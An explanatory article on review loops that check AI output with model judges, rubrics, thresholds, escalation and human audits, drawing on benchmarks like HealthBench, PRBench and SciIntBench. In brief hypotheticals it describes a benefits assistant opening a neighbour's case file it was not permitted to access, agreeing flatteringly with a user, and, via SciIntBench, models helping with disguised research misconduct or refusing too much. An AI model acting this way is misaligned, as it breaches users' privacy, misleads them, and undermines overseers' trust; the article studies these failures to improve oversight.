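# Review Loops for AI Output: Scoring, Thresholds, Routing and Audit

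## What a review loop does and what its stages are

A review loop is a procedure for checking the output of an AI system that produces more than people can read. A second model, the judge, scores each output against a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. A threshold sets the lowest score that passes. Outputs that score below it go to a stronger judge, to a human reviewer or back for revision. From time to time, someone also checks a sample by hand, including outputs that were released without a person reading them. These four stages are scoring, threshold, routing and audit.

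Review loops are used because AI can produce work faster than people can review it. In software development, a colleague traditionally reads each proposed change, called a "pull request", before it enters the shared code base. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that AI-assisted programmers now submit pull requests faster than their colleagues can read them. When management at one mid-sized company ordered a doubling of throughput with AI, the review load rose with it, and AI review largely replaced human review. The company StrongDM forbids human code review in the instructions for its coding agents, while others want a person accountable at every step. A review loop is a compromise in which people read some of the output, and most of its design concerns how to choose which part.

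*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that organisations work this way. The researchers surveyed practitioners behind 86 deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and interviewed 20 teams. Human evaluation was the main check for 74% of the deployed systems, and 52% used model judges. Two of the interviewed teams, including one that automates insurance approvals for clinicians, ran something close to the full loop. They sent cases with low judge confidence to experts, who also checked a random sample of the high-confidence cases. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks and finished in November 2025, and they warn against treating their percentages as estimates of prevalence.

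### One answer through the four stages

In a hypothetical case, a public agency runs an assistant that answers questions about benefits. A man who works part-time asks whether he can get help with his rent. The assistant says he can and lists the documents he needs, but it quotes last year's income limit.

The first stage is scoring, in which a judge receives the question, the answer, the rubric and the relevant facts, here the current benefit rules. A simple template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes judges at Meta that check conversations between customers and merchants' AI agents. The same sentence about delivery times can be true for one merchant and false for another, so all the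 judges use a single versioned store of evidence to avoid disagreements caused only by having different facts. The judge produces a verdict on each criterion and a total score based on those verdicts, often with written reasons. Some judges also return a confidence, which is the probability they assign to their own verdict. Confidence is separate from the score, so a judge that is almost certain an answer is bad returns a low score and a high confidence.

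The threshold turns that score into a decision. In Respan's *Route failures to human review*, a walkthrough from a vendor of evaluation software, a judge rates the helpfulness of customer-support replies on a five-point scale, and any reply below 3 goes to a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the threshold to the judge's confidence instead, so that confident verdicts stand and a stronger judge decides the rest. This can catch a mistaken favourable verdict, which a threshold on the score would let through. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

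Routing uses this decision to either release the output or pass it on. Passing it to a stronger judge or a reviewer is called escalation. The simplest alternative is to have the same system try again. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first searches the web for evidence. If it is still uncertain, it abstains and flags the case for human review, although the experiments included no human reviewers. Routing can also release an output that failed. LiteLLM's *LLM as a Judge* documentation describes a tool that sits between applications and models and lets operators either block a failed answer or only log it. With logging, the user still receives the failed answer, however strict the threshold. In the rent case, the agency's routing rule sends the answer to a reviewer, who replaces the outdated limit.

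The audit starts from a random sample of scored outputs, taken after routing. People judge the sample afresh, and their verdicts become reference labels against which the agency can measure the judge. At Meta, each disagreement between judge and auditors leads to a corrected label, a revised guideline or an improved judge. Luo and Gao report that the human reference itself needed revision, so the auditors' verdicts may also need correcting. Respan's walkthrough has no audit stage and passes replies that score 3 or more automatically, which makes it a filter and hardly a loop. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) criticises this kind of process as "open-loop", because nobody checks whether the score is trustworthy and nothing ensures that it changes the agent.

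### Reviewing outputs and reviewing a model

Teams also score outputs before they release a model or a new version of an application, often with the same judge, but they use these scores to make a different decision. Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations*, a guide from Google, recommends a fixed set of 10 to 30 handwritten inputs for basic checks. Developers run the set on every code change, aim for a 100% pass rate, and stop to fix the application if any check fails. The guide then suggests placing the same checks in the live application, where a failure triggers a retry of that one answer.

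A test before release might show that 5% of the benefits assistant's answers break some criterion, and the agency might find that good enough to launch. The review loop is still needed to identify which answers are bad once the assistant is in use, which the test cannot do. But a loop can keep holding back bad answers without anyone asking whether the assistant should be in service. Luo and Gao use the same judge for both the test and the loop, so that any difference between results before and after release must come from the data. Many teams have little to compare, though. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 75% had no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on trials of two versions with live users.

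### A day's answers in numbers

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 500 fail at least one criterion of the rubric. The judge flags 400 (80%) of those 500 and 950 (10%) of the 9,500 that meet every criterion. Reviewers therefore receive 1,350 answers, and the agency releases the other 8,650 unread.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a criterion | 400 | 100 | 500 |
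| Meets every criterion | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The 100 defective answers that the judge passes are false accepts, and the 950 sound answers that it flags are false alarms. The judge misses 20% of all defective answers, but these make up only about 1.2% of the answers released to the public unread. Without any review, 5% of released answers would be defective.

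That improvement takes reviewers' time, and seven in ten of the answers in their queue are sound. The judge flags only one sound answer in ten, but sound answers outnumber defective ones nineteen to one, so it flags more sound answers than defective ones despite its high detection rate. Coverage, the share of cases decided without escalation, is 86.5%.

The share of flagged answers (13.5%) is also a poor guide to the share of defective ones (5%). Luo and Gao give the relation between them:

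flagged share = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

Here TPR is the share of defective outputs that the judge flags, FPR is the share of sound outputs that it flags, and p is the true share of defective outputs. With the numbers above, the flagged share is 0.10 + (0.80 − 0.10) × 0.05 = 0.135. If p doubles to 0.10, the flagged share rises only to 0.17. The review queue grows by about a quarter, which a busy agency could easily attribute to chance or to a change in what people ask. The formula also assumes that the judge's two rates stay constant, and Luo and Gao advise measuring them again after any change to the product, the traffic, the guidelines or the judge.

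On an ordinary day, the agency cannot fill in the whole table. It knows the bottom row from its logs, and reviewers, if they judge correctly, split the 1,350 into 400 and 950. The agency does not know how many of the 8,650 were defective until someone audits a sample of them.

### Where the design comes from

Engineers worked out most of these ideas long before language models. C. K. Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, studied machines that read printed characters, a task made uncertain by worn print and electrical noise. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, described a system with one channel for each character and another for rejection, and sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. The resulting rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) states in modern terms, is to reject a case when the probability of its most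 likely class falls below a threshold. In a review loop, this is a confidence threshold with escalation. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that for an optimum system one can calculate the error rate directly from the way rejections vary with the threshold. AI judges still need an audit to establish their error rate, because the calculation depends on correct probabilities, and language models asked for their confidence often attach high probabilities to wrong answers, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* notes. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, also separate rejection for ambiguity, where a case could belong to more than one class, from rejection for novelty, where the model has seen little or nothing like the case, such as a question about a benefit introduced last week.

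Escalation on disagreement has a precedent in essay scoring. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure for essays in an American admissions test for graduate study. A person and a program called e-rater both score each essay. If the two scores are close enough, the human score stands. Otherwise, a second person scores the essay and the result is the average of the two human scores, unless these differ by more than a point, in which case the testing organisation obtains another human score. The program's score is used only to detect essays that need another reader, so a faulty program mostly wastes readers' time. *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Breyer, Attali and colleagues, 2014) tested a similar situation by deliberately biasing the program. The need for adjudication rose by between 5% and 8%,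 but agreement with all-human scoring improved, presumably because more essays got a second human reading. A review loop for AI output lacks this protection, since only the machine judges 8,650 of the answers each day.

The audit comes from factory inspection. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, set out to protect buyers from defective goods at the least cost of inspection. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in the handbook of the American standards institute NIST, describes this kind of sampling as a middle course between checking everything and checking nothing. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, give the example of a lot of 1,000 pieces for a buyer who will tolerate 3% defective. The inspector examines 170 pieces at random and accepts the lot if at most two are defective; otherwise he examines all the rest. A lot at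 the 3% limit still has a 10% chance of acceptance, the "consumer's risk". If production normally runs at 0.45% defective, a lot has a 4.2% chance of failing, the "producer's risk", and at that rate the inspector examines an average of 205 pieces instead of 1,000. The paper also describes a version with routing, in which a doubtful first sample leads to a second before the inspector decides whether to examine the whole lot.

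The two risks resemble false accepts and false alarms, except that they concern whole lots. A larger difference is that a factory takes a sample to decide whether to accept a lot, while a review loop's audit is mainly for estimating quality, because the answers it samples may already have reached the people who asked. Dodge and Romig say expressly that they do not use their samples to estimate quality.

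### Judge error and the incomplete rubric

Dodge and Romig assume that inspection catches every defect and that someone has already decided what a good piece is. They define a defect as a departure from a stated requirement or from accepted standards of workmanship. A review loop cannot take either assumption for granted.

When the first assumption fails, the judge makes an error that a better judge would avoid, giving a wrong verdict on a criterion in the rubric. Suppose the agency's rubric requires the income limit to match the current rules, and the judge marks last year's limit as correct. Similar errors probably occur with a real chatbot, comparable to the benefits assistant, that answers students' questions about university policy. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a model judge and human raters scored its answers from 0 to 2. Their average scores nearly matched on whether answers kept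 to the source text (1.667 from the judge, 1.632 from the raters). On correctness, the judge scored answers higher than the raters did (1.442 against 1.240), and agreement on individual answers was only slightly better than chance (a weighted kappa of 0.144, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Human raters also make mistakes, so some of these disagreements may not be judge errors.

The second assumption fails when the rubric omits a property that the output's quality depends on. In an opinion article for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a scheme but leaves out the application deadline. If the rubric covers only the accuracy of the stated facts, even a perfect judge passes this answer. In the table above, it would count among the 9,500 that meet every criterion, not among the 100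 false accepts.

Tallam advises correcting the verdict when an evaluator has missed a date, but updating the rubric and rechecking earlier batches when the rubric omits the deadline. Disagreement among reviewers does not reliably show which fault is present, because reviewers who all follow the same incomplete rubric may not disagree at all. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, treats low agreement as a possible sign of an ambiguous rubric or of a question on which experts really differ.

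## What a rubric can ask for besides correctness

Doctors, lawyers and financial analysts have written tens of thousands of criteria for published rubrics. Many concern qualities other than correctness, such as completeness and clear communication. These rubrics are meant for testing models, usually before release, but an agency building a review loop can borrow their categories.

Many of these rubrics follow HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Each conversation has its own rubric, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the benchmark. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five "axes". *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists these as accuracy, completeness, communication quality, instruction following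 and context awareness, meaning whether the answer suits the user's role, region and earlier messages. The conversations fall into seven themes, such as emergency referrals, global health and responding under uncertainty.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, with 1,022 criteria. Less than a third of the criteria concern accuracy. There are 442 for completeness, 301 for accuracy, 162 for context awareness, 75 for communication and 41 for instruction following.

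*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to law and finance, where 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Its legal categories separate three things that a benefits rubric might lump together as correctness: stating the law correctly, applying it to the facts, and addressing procedure, including deadlines. An agency that started from these categories would have one for the application deadline that the chatbot in the Hindustan Times article left out. The other legal categories cover uncertainty, practical usefulness, disclosure of risks, additional insight and instructions. Finance adds "process transparency", which requires formulas, reasoning steps or references that another professional could check. Neither field has a category for concision or tone. *PRBench* compared answer length separately and found that some models used far more text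 than others to reach a similar score.

### What the judge has to see

A criterion is of little use if the judge lacks the material to check it. The table groups the main kinds of criteria by the material the judge needs, with examples for the question about rent.

| The judge needs | Kinds of criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer and the question | Completeness, relevance, concision, tone | "States that applications close on 31 March" |
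| The user's situation | Stated uncertainty, potential for harm, flattery | "Says that the result depends on household income, which the user has not given" |
| Outside facts | Accuracy, traceable evidence, fit to the local context | "The regulation cited contains the income limit quoted" |
| The record of steps | Authorised actions | "Opened no file except the user's own" |
| Many outputs | Equal treatment, consistency | "Mentions the free advice service equally often to all groups" |

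Rubrics often measure completeness by counting. One PRBench task asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without forced sales. An answer earns 10 points for giving at least three numerical warning signs and another 10 for stating all four steps to take after a warning. An answer with only three of the four steps earns nothing from the second criterion. Putting four steps in one criterion is hard to reconcile with PRBench's rule that each criterion should test only one thing.

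Rubrics often assess relevance with a negative criterion. PRBench gives the example of deducting points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when the question has nothing to do with it. Concision is harder to specify because the right length depends on the question. HealthBench has a theme for answers that are too brief or too long. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric-based judging, treats length as a choice between categories instead of a scale on which more is better. Criteria for tone might require plain language or forbid blaming the user for a late application.

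A rubric writer can put the necessary facts into the criterion so that the judge can decide from the answer alone. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) make this a rule in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*. In their example, a criterion should ask whether an answer mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa, not whether it "mentions the capital of Canada". But the fact can go out of date. If the agency writes the income limit into a criterion and forgets to update it, even a judge that applies the criterion perfectly will reward last year's limit and penalise the correct one. Hisada and colleagues point to the same problem in medicine, where guidelines and vaccination programmes change.

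A rubric can ask for stated uncertainty, but how much is appropriate depends on what the user has said. In a HealthBench conversation that Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce, a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give more information, and an answer earns five points for appropriate hedging. But if a user has already given their household income, an answer that says "it depends on your income" is evasive. The judge can only tell whether hedging is appropriate by reading what the user wrote.

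How much harm an answer can do also depends on the situation. HealthBench's emergency theme covers both failing to send someone to urgent care and sending them there needlessly, because either can do harm. "Payment usually takes six weeks" is a harmless answer for most people who ask about rent support, but someone facing eviction on Friday needs to hear about emergency help.

Flattery means telling users what they want to hear. Suppose the man writes that his tips surely do not count as income, and the assistant agrees. The reply sounds friendly and may even be right. To recognise flattery, the judge needs his message and the rules, and even then one answer may not show whether the assistant would have said the same to someone with the opposite opinion. Neither HealthBench nor PRBench has a category for flattery.

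### Evidence and local facts

A rubric can also ask for traceable evidence. A judge can tell from the answer alone whether it cites a source, but needs access to that source to check whether the source supports the claim, which is the more useful test. Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, give their judges the synthetic health records behind each answer. The judges check every value and year against the record, and separately score whether the claims are traceable to evidence.

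The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench shows how much local context can matter. In one conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, a user describes acute chest pain. Hisada and colleagues first had the rubric translated into Japanese without other changes, so it still required Brazilian emergency numbers. An answer from Claude Opus 5.5 advised the user to call 119, the Japanese number, and not to drive. It scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the version physicians had adapted. Of 54 answers from 18 models, none met the translated criterion for an emergency call, while 48 met the adapted one. The other six recommended an ambulance or a hospital but did not give the number.

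This hardly showed in the average scores. Across all conversations, adapting the rubric raised the mean score by only 0.027 and left the ranking of the models mostly unchanged. Yet when the researchers scored identical answers under both versions, verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when the judge rescored unchanged ones. The translated rubric may be adequate for choosing between models, but a stable ranking gives little assurance for a review loop, which uses the score of each answer to decide whether to release it.

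### Steps an agent was not allowed to take

An AI agent can reach a correct answer in an unacceptable way. Suppose the benefits assistant has access to case files and opens a neighbour's file to check rents in the building. Its reply may be accurate, complete and polite, and a judge that sees only the reply has no grounds to mark it down.

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, wrote rubrics with four dimensions and used them to train agents: whether the agent used only permitted tools in a safe order, whether it passed safe and correct inputs to them, whether its response was safe, and whether it helped the user. Many criteria come from templates. One template requires the agent to have called a particular tool, and each task's rubric specifies which tool. Ordinary programs check almost all of these criteria against the record of the agent's steps, and a model judge decides only whether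 the agent refused the task.

It is unusually easy to check whether an agent's actions were allowed, provided that the log is complete and someone has decided what the agent may do. A log can show that the agent opened file 4417, but it cannot show whether that was allowed unless it also links the file to the person asking. HealthBench and PRBench score only the final response, so an agency that borrowed their categories would have to add this criterion itself.

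*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, gives another reason to look at intermediate steps. A model can reach the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. In the rent case, it might confuse monthly with yearly income and still correctly find that the man qualifies, but the same mistake could lead to a wrong decision for the next applicant.

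### Properties of many outputs

Unequal treatment of groups differs from every fault discussed so far, because a judge cannot detect it from a single answer, however much it knows about that answer. Suppose the agency funds a free advice service that helps people fill in the form. The assistant's answer to the man is correct but does not mention the service, and no criterion requires it to. An assistant that never mentions the service would give him the same answer, word for word, as one that leaves it out only for people with foreign surnames like his. A score based only on his question and the answer must therefore be the same for both assistants, although only the second discriminates.

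Adding a criterion that every answer must mention the service does not change this, because the man's answer would lose the same point under either assistant. The difference appears only when someone compares how often each group's answers meet the criterion.

The same is true of errors. Suppose 2,000 of the day's 10,000 questions come from people writing in a second language, and 300 of the 500 defective answers go to them. Their defect rate is 15%, compared with 2.5% for everyone else, but the overall rate is still 5%. Even if a judge scored all 10,000 answers correctly, no single verdict would show the gap.

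Comparing groups requires a record of who belongs to each one, which an agency may not have or may not be allowed to keep. The groups may also ask different questions, so a gap between them does not prove that the assistant treats similar cases differently. A cleaner method is to send the assistant the same question several times, changing only one detail, such as the name.

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) uses matched questions to study research integrity, which can be judged only partly from single outputs. Its 270 scenarios cover ten categories, including fabricated data, plagiarism and peer review. A typical request might be for help playing down inconvenient findings to give a paper a stronger story. A fluent and useful reply would meet most ordinary criteria but fail one that forbids assisting with misconduct. A judge can check for this failure in a single reply.

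Each scenario also comes in four versions, ranging from an open request for misconduct to a heavily disguised one, plus a legitimate request to catch models that refuse too much. Across 16 models, the average refusal rate fell from 79.4% for the most open version to 28.3% for the most disguised. Some of that fall may be reasonable, since disguised requests are also more ambiguous. But a reviewer who saw only a refusal of the open version would not know that the same model usually helps when the user disguises the request.

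The approach would also work for flattery. The agency could ask whether tips count as income, once neutrally and once with the user insisting that they do not, and compare the replies. A review loop that scores answers one at a time will not make this comparison by itself, because users rarely send matched questions.

### From verdicts to one score

Once the judge has a verdict on each criterion, a formula turns them into a score. HealthBench and PRBench use a normalised weighted sum:

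score = (sum of wᵢ × vᵢ over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the answer fits the criterion's description and 0 otherwise. For a criterion with a negative weight, vᵢ = 1 means the fault is present. The best possible score is 1. Penalties can push the total below zero, in which case Ravichandran and colleagues set it to zero.

In one worked example, the answer being scored is for a clinician whose haemophilia patient keeps bleeding despite treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for an instruction to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and it deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The answer mentions fluids but gives no dose and doesn't tell the clinician to call for help. Its total is −10 + 7 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, which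 is raised to 0. If it had told the clinician to call for help at the start, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. That omission lowers the total by 20 points because the answer misses the 10 points for the instruction and also loses 10 for leaving it out. Akyürek and colleagues forbid such overlaps in PRBench for this reason, although a rubric's author might want a double penalty for something this serious.

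Different formulas give different scores for the same verdicts. When Akyürek and colleagues compare categories, they use a version that places the worst possible answer at 0 and the best at 1:

score = (sum of wᵢ × vᵢ + P) ÷ (sum of the positive wᵢ + P)

P is the total of all possible penalties, written as a positive number. The haemophilia answer now scores (−3 + 10) ÷ 35 = 0.20, and the version with a call for help scores 27 ÷ 35 = 0.77. A threshold of 0.7 would stop the better answer under the first formula and release it under the second, so a team that changes its formula must also reconsider its threshold. For rubrics that contain only penalties, where the first formula would divide by zero, Rao and Callison-Burch start the score at 1 and lower it in proportion to the penalties.

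The weights are judgements too. PRBench's experts first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level, a process meant to make the weights more consistent. Carefully written rubrics can still contain mistakes. Hisada and colleagues found that the original HealthBench criteria caused over a third of the problems they corrected. One rubric deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and another awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication.

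### Vetoes and minimums

A weighted sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which is sensible when an answer is wordy but dangerous when it is harmful. Suppose the agency's rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and a pass mark of 0.85. The assistant correctly tells the man that he qualifies, lists the documents, gives the deadline, cites the regulation and writes clearly. It also suggests that he put off paying his rent until the first payment arrives, so he could lose his home. The answer meets every criterion except the one on harm, so it scores 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90 and the agency releases it.

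The judge correctly reported the harm, but the other criteria outweighed it in the formula, so the answer passed. It would be among the 100 defective answers that pass in the earlier table of a day's answers, and a better judge would not have stopped it.

Giving harm more weight helps only for a while. If harm has a weight of 2 and the other criteria stay at 1, the answer scores 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82 and fails. But if the agency later adds ten more criteria, each with a weight of 1, and the answer meets them all, it scores 19 ÷ 21 = 0.90 and passes again. Each added criterion would weaken the protection unless someone recalculated the weights.

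A veto avoids this by preventing points on other criteria from making up for a failure on the harm criterion. An answer is released only if it scores at least 0.85 and meets the harm criterion. The rent answer still scores 0.90 but now goes to a reviewer, however many other criteria the rubric contains.

When verdicts are graded, the agency can apply the same idea by setting a minimum score for each criterion. Suppose the judge can give 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and another answer mentions the danger of rent arrears but plays it down. It receives 0.5 for harm and 1 for everything else, for an overall score of 0.95. With a minimum of 0.5 on harm, this answer would pass and the one that received 0 would fail, while with a minimum of 1 both would fail. The agency could set a lower minimum for tone, or none.

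Kim and colleagues faced this problem when they evaluated their assistant for health check-ups. Their rubric has seven parts, each scored from 0 to 2, with slightly more weight on numerical accuracy and medical safety. If all seven parts apply, an answer with zero for medical safety and full marks elsewhere still gets about 1.67 out of 2, close to the 1.70 average for the simpler of the two systems they compared. They therefore recorded critical failures separately, so that a high average could not hide them. The more elaborate system raised the average to 1.80, but the share of answers with a critical failure fell only from 15.0% to 13.3%. The researchers work for the company that built the assistant, and both measures come from a model judge scoring answers to 120 questions about synthetic records. The comparison is still useful because the average alone would have suggested a clear improvement.

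Some rules that look like vetoes only lower the score. In RUBAS, an agent that breaks a "non-negotiable" criterion gets a penalty score for the whole dimension, such as tool use. The formula averages that dimension with the others, so good work elsewhere can partly offset the penalty. This may suit training, where the score only has to rank one attempt above another, but a release decision needs a rule that blocks the answer.

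Vetoes also make the judge's mistakes more consequential. If the judge wrongly reports harm in 2% of the 9,500 sound answers, one veto stops 190 of them a day. If the mistakes are independent, ten vetoes with the same error rate would stop about 18% of sound answers, or about 1,740 a day. An agency with a limited number of reviewers can therefore use only a few vetoes.

A rubric must also specify what happens when the judge cannot tell whether an answer meets a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch let a judge answer "cannot assess", and in most of their tests they drop that criterion from the calculation. In the rent example, dropping the harm criterion would raise the score from 0.90 to a perfect 1.00. For a veto criterion, it is safer to treat "cannot assess" as a failure and send the answer to a person.

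### Fixed criteria or an overall judgement

A judge could simply say how good an answer is. Chen and colleagues call that approach holistic, and contrast it with analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no statements.

Rao and Callison-Burch argue for judging each criterion separately. This reduces the risk of halo effects, in which a well-written answer gets undeserved credit for accuracy. It also lets a team measure how reliable the judge is on each criterion, and perhaps stop relying on it for one of them. Whoever revises the answer can learn what to fix from a list of failed criteria, but not from an overall score such as 6 out of 10.

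A rubric contains only what its writers thought of. Akyürek and colleagues require the criteria for each task to cover every aspect of a perfect response, and they asked independent experts to check them. The experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, but they judged each one separately as justified or not, which cannot show that a criterion is missing. Someone who reads the whole answer without a rubric at least has a chance of noticing something the criteria leave out.

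Some knowledge is also hard to write down. Abdoli and colleagues had native speakers write rubrics for questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, then compared how these speakers and five model judges scored the answers. The models had the most trouble with criteria that depended on a native speaker's sense of what is appropriate, rather than on whether the answer stated a particular fact. Only one expert scored each answer, so some of the disagreement may come from individual taste. The results still suggest that dividing an overall judgement into criteria does not remove the need for judgement.

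The health check-up study allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Two quality-assurance specialists chose the better answer in each of 120 pairs, with a page of guidance but no scores to fill in. They agreed on 110. The main model judge, which scored each answer against the rubric, gave both answers the same total in 46 pairs. The specialists disagreed on only ten pairs, so they must have preferred the same answer in at least 36 of those 46. They may have noticed something the rubric doesn't cover, or the rubric's scale may have been too coarse to separate two good answers. They may also have liked longer answers, since their preference for the more elaborate system mostly disappeared in the 22 pairs of similar length.

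Abdoli and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their experts write the positive criteria from their own ideal answer before any model has answered. After reading each response, they add negative criteria for the errors they find, including errors that nobody expected. The benefits agency could do the same for the 1,350 answers a day that its reviewers read. The other 8,650 would get only the fixed list, because a person has to read an answer to add criteria for its errors.

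## How an AI judge turns criteria into scores, and its errors

The judge receives a prompt containing the material to assess and instructions for reaching a verdict. In SciIntBench, the research-integrity test discussed above, Meguimtsop and colleagues tell the judge to act as a research integrity officer. Their prompt lists the categories of misconduct and defines the two possible verdicts (compliance and refusal). They ask the judge to write its reasoning before giving a verdict. The judge returns both as JSON, a text format that other programs can read.

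An AI judge sometimes fails to return a usable verdict. Out of 21,600 responses, GPT-5.5 returned a valid verdict on 99.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 95.5%. At the lower rate, about 450 of the benefits agency's 10,000 daily answers would have no verdict, and the agency would need a rule for handling them.

A newer kind of judge, the decision model, returns only a probability for each permitted verdict, such as 0.93 for "met" and 0.07 for "not met". In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against three inexpensive language models on nine sets of human-labelled verdicts. The language models cost at least 16 times as much. Jev was significantly less accurate than a language model in four of 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in another four. Decision models don't explain their verdicts,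 so a reviewer who receives a flagged answer learns which criterion it failed but not why.

### One call, many calls or a program

If the agency's rubric has ten criteria, the judge can assess them all in one call or each in a separate call. Separate calls would raise the daily total from 10,000 calls to 100,000, although Rao and Callison-Burch note that the cost rises far less than the number of calls. Separate calls should reduce halo effects, but when the researchers ran their language models both ways, their conclusions about accuracy, cost and shared errors stayed the same. The agency can therefore reasonably start with a single call that returns a separate verdict for each criterion.

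Some criteria don't need an AI judge because an ordinary program can count words, test whether a link works or compare a quoted income limit with the current one. Language models can be poor at such tasks. In a test of the Autorubric framework on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the answers labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. Programs are less useful when the wording can vary. A program that searches for "31 March" would fail an answer that gives the deadline as "the last day of March" and pass one that says "31 March is no longer the deadline".

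### Agreement with reference labels

The simplest measure of a judge is raw agreement, the share of its verdicts that match the reference labels. It can be very misleading when defects are rare. The table compares the agency's judge with two more lenient ones on the same 10,000 answers, assuming the reference labels are correct.

| | Agency's judge | Lenient judge | Judge that passes everything |
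|---|---|---|---|
| Defective answers flagged, out of 500 | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| Sound answers flagged, out of 9,500 | 950 | 30 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 89.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0 |

By raw agreement, the judge that detects nothing is the best of the three. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

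The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each side flags an answer. The agency's judge flags 13.5% of answers and the reference labels mark 5% as defective, so by chance both would flag 0.135 × 0.05 of the answers and both would pass 0.865 × 0.95, for a total of 0.8285. With an observed agreement of 0.895, kappa is (0.895 − 0.8285) ÷ (1 − 0.8285), or about 0.39.

Real judges can be nearly this lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked AI-written feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. They correctly identified more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the reference labels on 92% of the agency's answers, yet pass 375 of the 500 defective ones.

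Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the share of defective answers. If half of all answers were defective, the agency's judge would have a kappa of 0.70 instead of 0.39, although it would still catch 80% of defective answers and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. A kappa from one study is therefore a poor guide to a setting where defects are much rarer. The two rates are more informative, and they can also be used to correct an estimate of overall quality for the judge's errors, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains.

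An average can also hide a type of case that the judge handles badly, as the human audit of SciIntBench shows. Three people independently labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, and Meguimtsop and colleagues used the majority label as the reference. The judge, GPT-5.5, matched it on 90.8% of the 997 responses that all three had labelled, with a kappa of 0.857. For "covert" requests, which present misconduct in ordinary research language, agreement was only 77.7% and kappa 0.545. People also found these difficult, and all three agreed on only 77.2% of them. The judge's agreement with the reference rose to 96.5% for the most disguised requests, perhaps because they ask for something concrete, such as invented table entries, which makes it easier to see whether the model provided it.

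The overall kappa of 0.857 is probably inflated. It seems to combine requests for misconduct with legitimate requests, and each type has its own pair of labels. The judge can't confuse one pair with the other, so combining them lowers the agreement expected by chance and raises kappa.

### Five judges and six Rwandan clinicians

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) compared AI judges with clinicians on a broader rubric, using a random sample of 524 question-response pairs. Rwandan community health workers wrote the questions as simulated requests for clinical advice, and AI models and local clinicians answered them.

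Six other clinicians, from Butaro District Hospital, rated the responses from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including medical accuracy, omissions, possible harm and understanding of the local context. They worked in two groups of three. In each group, two members rated each response independently, then discussed any ratings that were more than one point apart, with the third as supervisor. Five AI judges received the same rubric, four examples with human scores and an instruction to ignore length. Each judge returned all 11 scores in one reply.

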